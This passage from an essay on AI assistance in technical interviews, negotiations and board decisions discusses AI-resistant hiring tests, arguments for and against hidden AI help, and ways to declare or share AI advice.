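| Jane Street (trial) | Language models in a few rounds | Software design, checking the quality of code |

Newton says Canva's interviews give "strong predictive signals" about candidates but offers no figures. People with little AI experience often struggled because they couldn't tell when its suggestions were poor.

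Candidates still differ when they can use AI openly. Jenney (2026), in *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews*, recalls interviews at an AI startup that allowed any tool. About 20% of the candidates couldn't explain how their own solutions worked. One had a correct program but couldn't say what its first line did.

Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* gives the most detailed account of results, from a take-home test at Anthropic for engineers who make programs run faster. Hume reports that more than 1,000 candidates have taken the test since early 2024, with permission to use AI. It worked well at first. An early candidate who scored far above the rest soon solved a problem that was blocking a launch, and the team hired several of its best engineers straight from university because of their results.

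By May 2025 more than half the candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude. Claude Opus 4 beat almost everyone within the four-hour limit, so Hume made the test harder and cut the limit to two hours. Opus 4.5 then equalled the best human result in that time. As in correspondence chess, people working with the AI could outperform it until it became good enough that they added little within the rules of the event.

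Hume didn't want to ban AI, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce. Colleagues also suggested passing only people who did much better than Claude alone, but Hume feared that candidates would fall behind such a fast model and end up watching it work. The third version consists of odd puzzles with a tiny set of permitted instructions. Opus 4.5 failed to solve them, but the test no longer resembles the job. Models have improved considerably since Hume described the puzzles in January 2026, so candidates' advantage over them may not last either.

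In October 2026 Felix Rieseberg, another manager at Anthropic, dropped the coding interview for one team without settling on a replacement, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026). The article also cites a ZipRecruiter survey in which about 70% of employers, apparently counting only those in the information sector, had moved skills tests to supervised or in-person sessions to keep AI out.

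### The case that it isn't cheating

Sellers of coaching tools argue that using AI is an ordinary skill. In its 2025 manifesto, Cluely compared its product to the calculator, the spellchecker and Google, which it said people also called cheating until they got used to them. It argued that models can supply facts and code in seconds, so the most capable person is now the one who asks the right question. It concluded that nobody is cheating once everyone uses such help. Roy Lee applied the same reasoning to interviews, arguing that programmers work with AI, so testing them as if they don't makes little sense.

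CoderPad, which supplies the software for Meta's new interviews, also describes AI use as part of the job in *AI in the interview isn’t cheating—it’s the job. Just ask Meta*: "It's not 'cheating,' it's how the job is evolving." Exponent reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code by April 2026, so an interview without AI may well test skills that an engineer there rarely needs.

This is a good argument for allowing AI, but not for hiding it. A candidate who is good at directing a model should want the interviewer to watch. The calculator comparison also doesn't justify hiding it, because an exam board that allows calculators tells everyone and sets different questions.

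One problem with open use is unequal access. Canva's candidates bring their own tools, so some may have better ones. GitLab proposes to lend everyone the same assistant for this reason, though practice with AI will still matter. Jane Street tells candidates that they don't need a well-developed method for working with AI agents.

The organiser also learns less about the person, because live advice tends to help weak performers most. This matters less if the person will always have the same tool at work, and more if they will have to handle an emergency or judge the tool's mistakes.

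The most serious objection is that people can make decisions they haven't thought through. Two negotiators can simply read out their models' proposals and sign the contract, and a board can approve an acquisition in the same way. Hume's worry about candidates who understand Claude's work only afterwards also applies here, where real money is at stake.

### Hiring on work instead of answers

An employer can pay finalists to do a few days of real work with the tools they would have in the job. Finalists gain little from hidden help when help is openly available, and the employer sees how they deal with colleagues and changed instructions. But people with a job or children to care for may be unable to attend for that long. The employer can also afford to run the trial for only a few finalists, so it still needs some way to choose them.

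Probation gives the employer months of evidence, but a hiring mistake costs more. Suppose one new hire in five fails after three months on a salary of $6,000 a month. The employer has paid that person $18,000, which adds $4,500 to the cost of each of the four who stay, before counting training and lost time. The person who fails may also have given up a secure job.

Meta's combination of one round with AI and one without is cheaper. It shows what the candidate can do alone and how they use a model, but the employer still has to enforce a ban in the round without AI. Enforcing it is easier for a single hour in a supervised room than for a series of video calls.

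*AI Interview Success* (Hörnlund, 2025) adds a rule from Canva's interviews that candidates should say what they think about a question before they get help from AI. The interviewer then hears some of the candidate's own reasoning, though in a remote interview a second, hidden tool could still supply that first answer.

### Negotiating with declared help

Negotiators can exchange written offers, with a day or more for each reply. Both sides can then consult whomever they like, and neither takes a quick answer as a sign of knowledge or confidence. They lose tone of voice, the chance to explore several ideas in a few minutes, and some of the trust that comes from talking. Two people who will run a business together may each want to know how the other thinks without help.

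Negotiators can also keep talking but declare their AI tools. An agreement at the start could say which tools each side may use, whether the tools record the conversation and who may keep the data. Each side gives up some secrecy about how it prepares its offers, and neither can prove that it has no other tool. A large company's specialised system may also be much better than the free chatbot the other side uses.

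Giving both sides equal advice would do less harm in a negotiation than in chess, because a deal can leave both sides better off. But in the trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues, giving all players access to AI produced no clear gain.

A compromise based on the tennis rule could ban devices while people are talking and add a break every half hour in which anyone may consult anything. The talks would take longer and lose momentum. Someone could still wear an earpiece, but they would gain less from it because they could get advice openly within half an hour.

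### One adviser for the whole board

A board can replace private chatbots with one approved AI adviser whose answers all the directors see. The company can choose a supplier that protects its data, and the secretary can record each question and answer. Directors can also challenge an answer in front of the others, which they can't do when a colleague quietly repeats advice from a laptop.

However, a shared adviser can make everyone miss the same thing. Suppose each of five directors has a 30% chance of noticing a serious flaw in an acquisition, independently of the others. The chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If they all rely on the same AI instead, and it detects such flaws 70% of the time, the chance falls to 70%, even though the AI is much better at this than any single director.

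The board can keep both the directors' judgement and the AI's by having directors write down their views before anyone consults the AI. If the AI's mistakes are independent of theirs, the chance of catching the flaw rises to 1 − 0.7⁵ × 0.3, or 95%. In practice the gain will be smaller, because directors and AI read the same board papers and may be misled by the same omission. Writing down views first also takes time and may make directors reluctant to change their minds.

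The record may also discourage directors from asking naive or awkward questions if a court could later read them, and some may take those questions back to a private chatbot. A board could record only the AI's answers and the final reasons for a decision, which would protect frank discussion but make it harder to find out later who had relied on bad advice.
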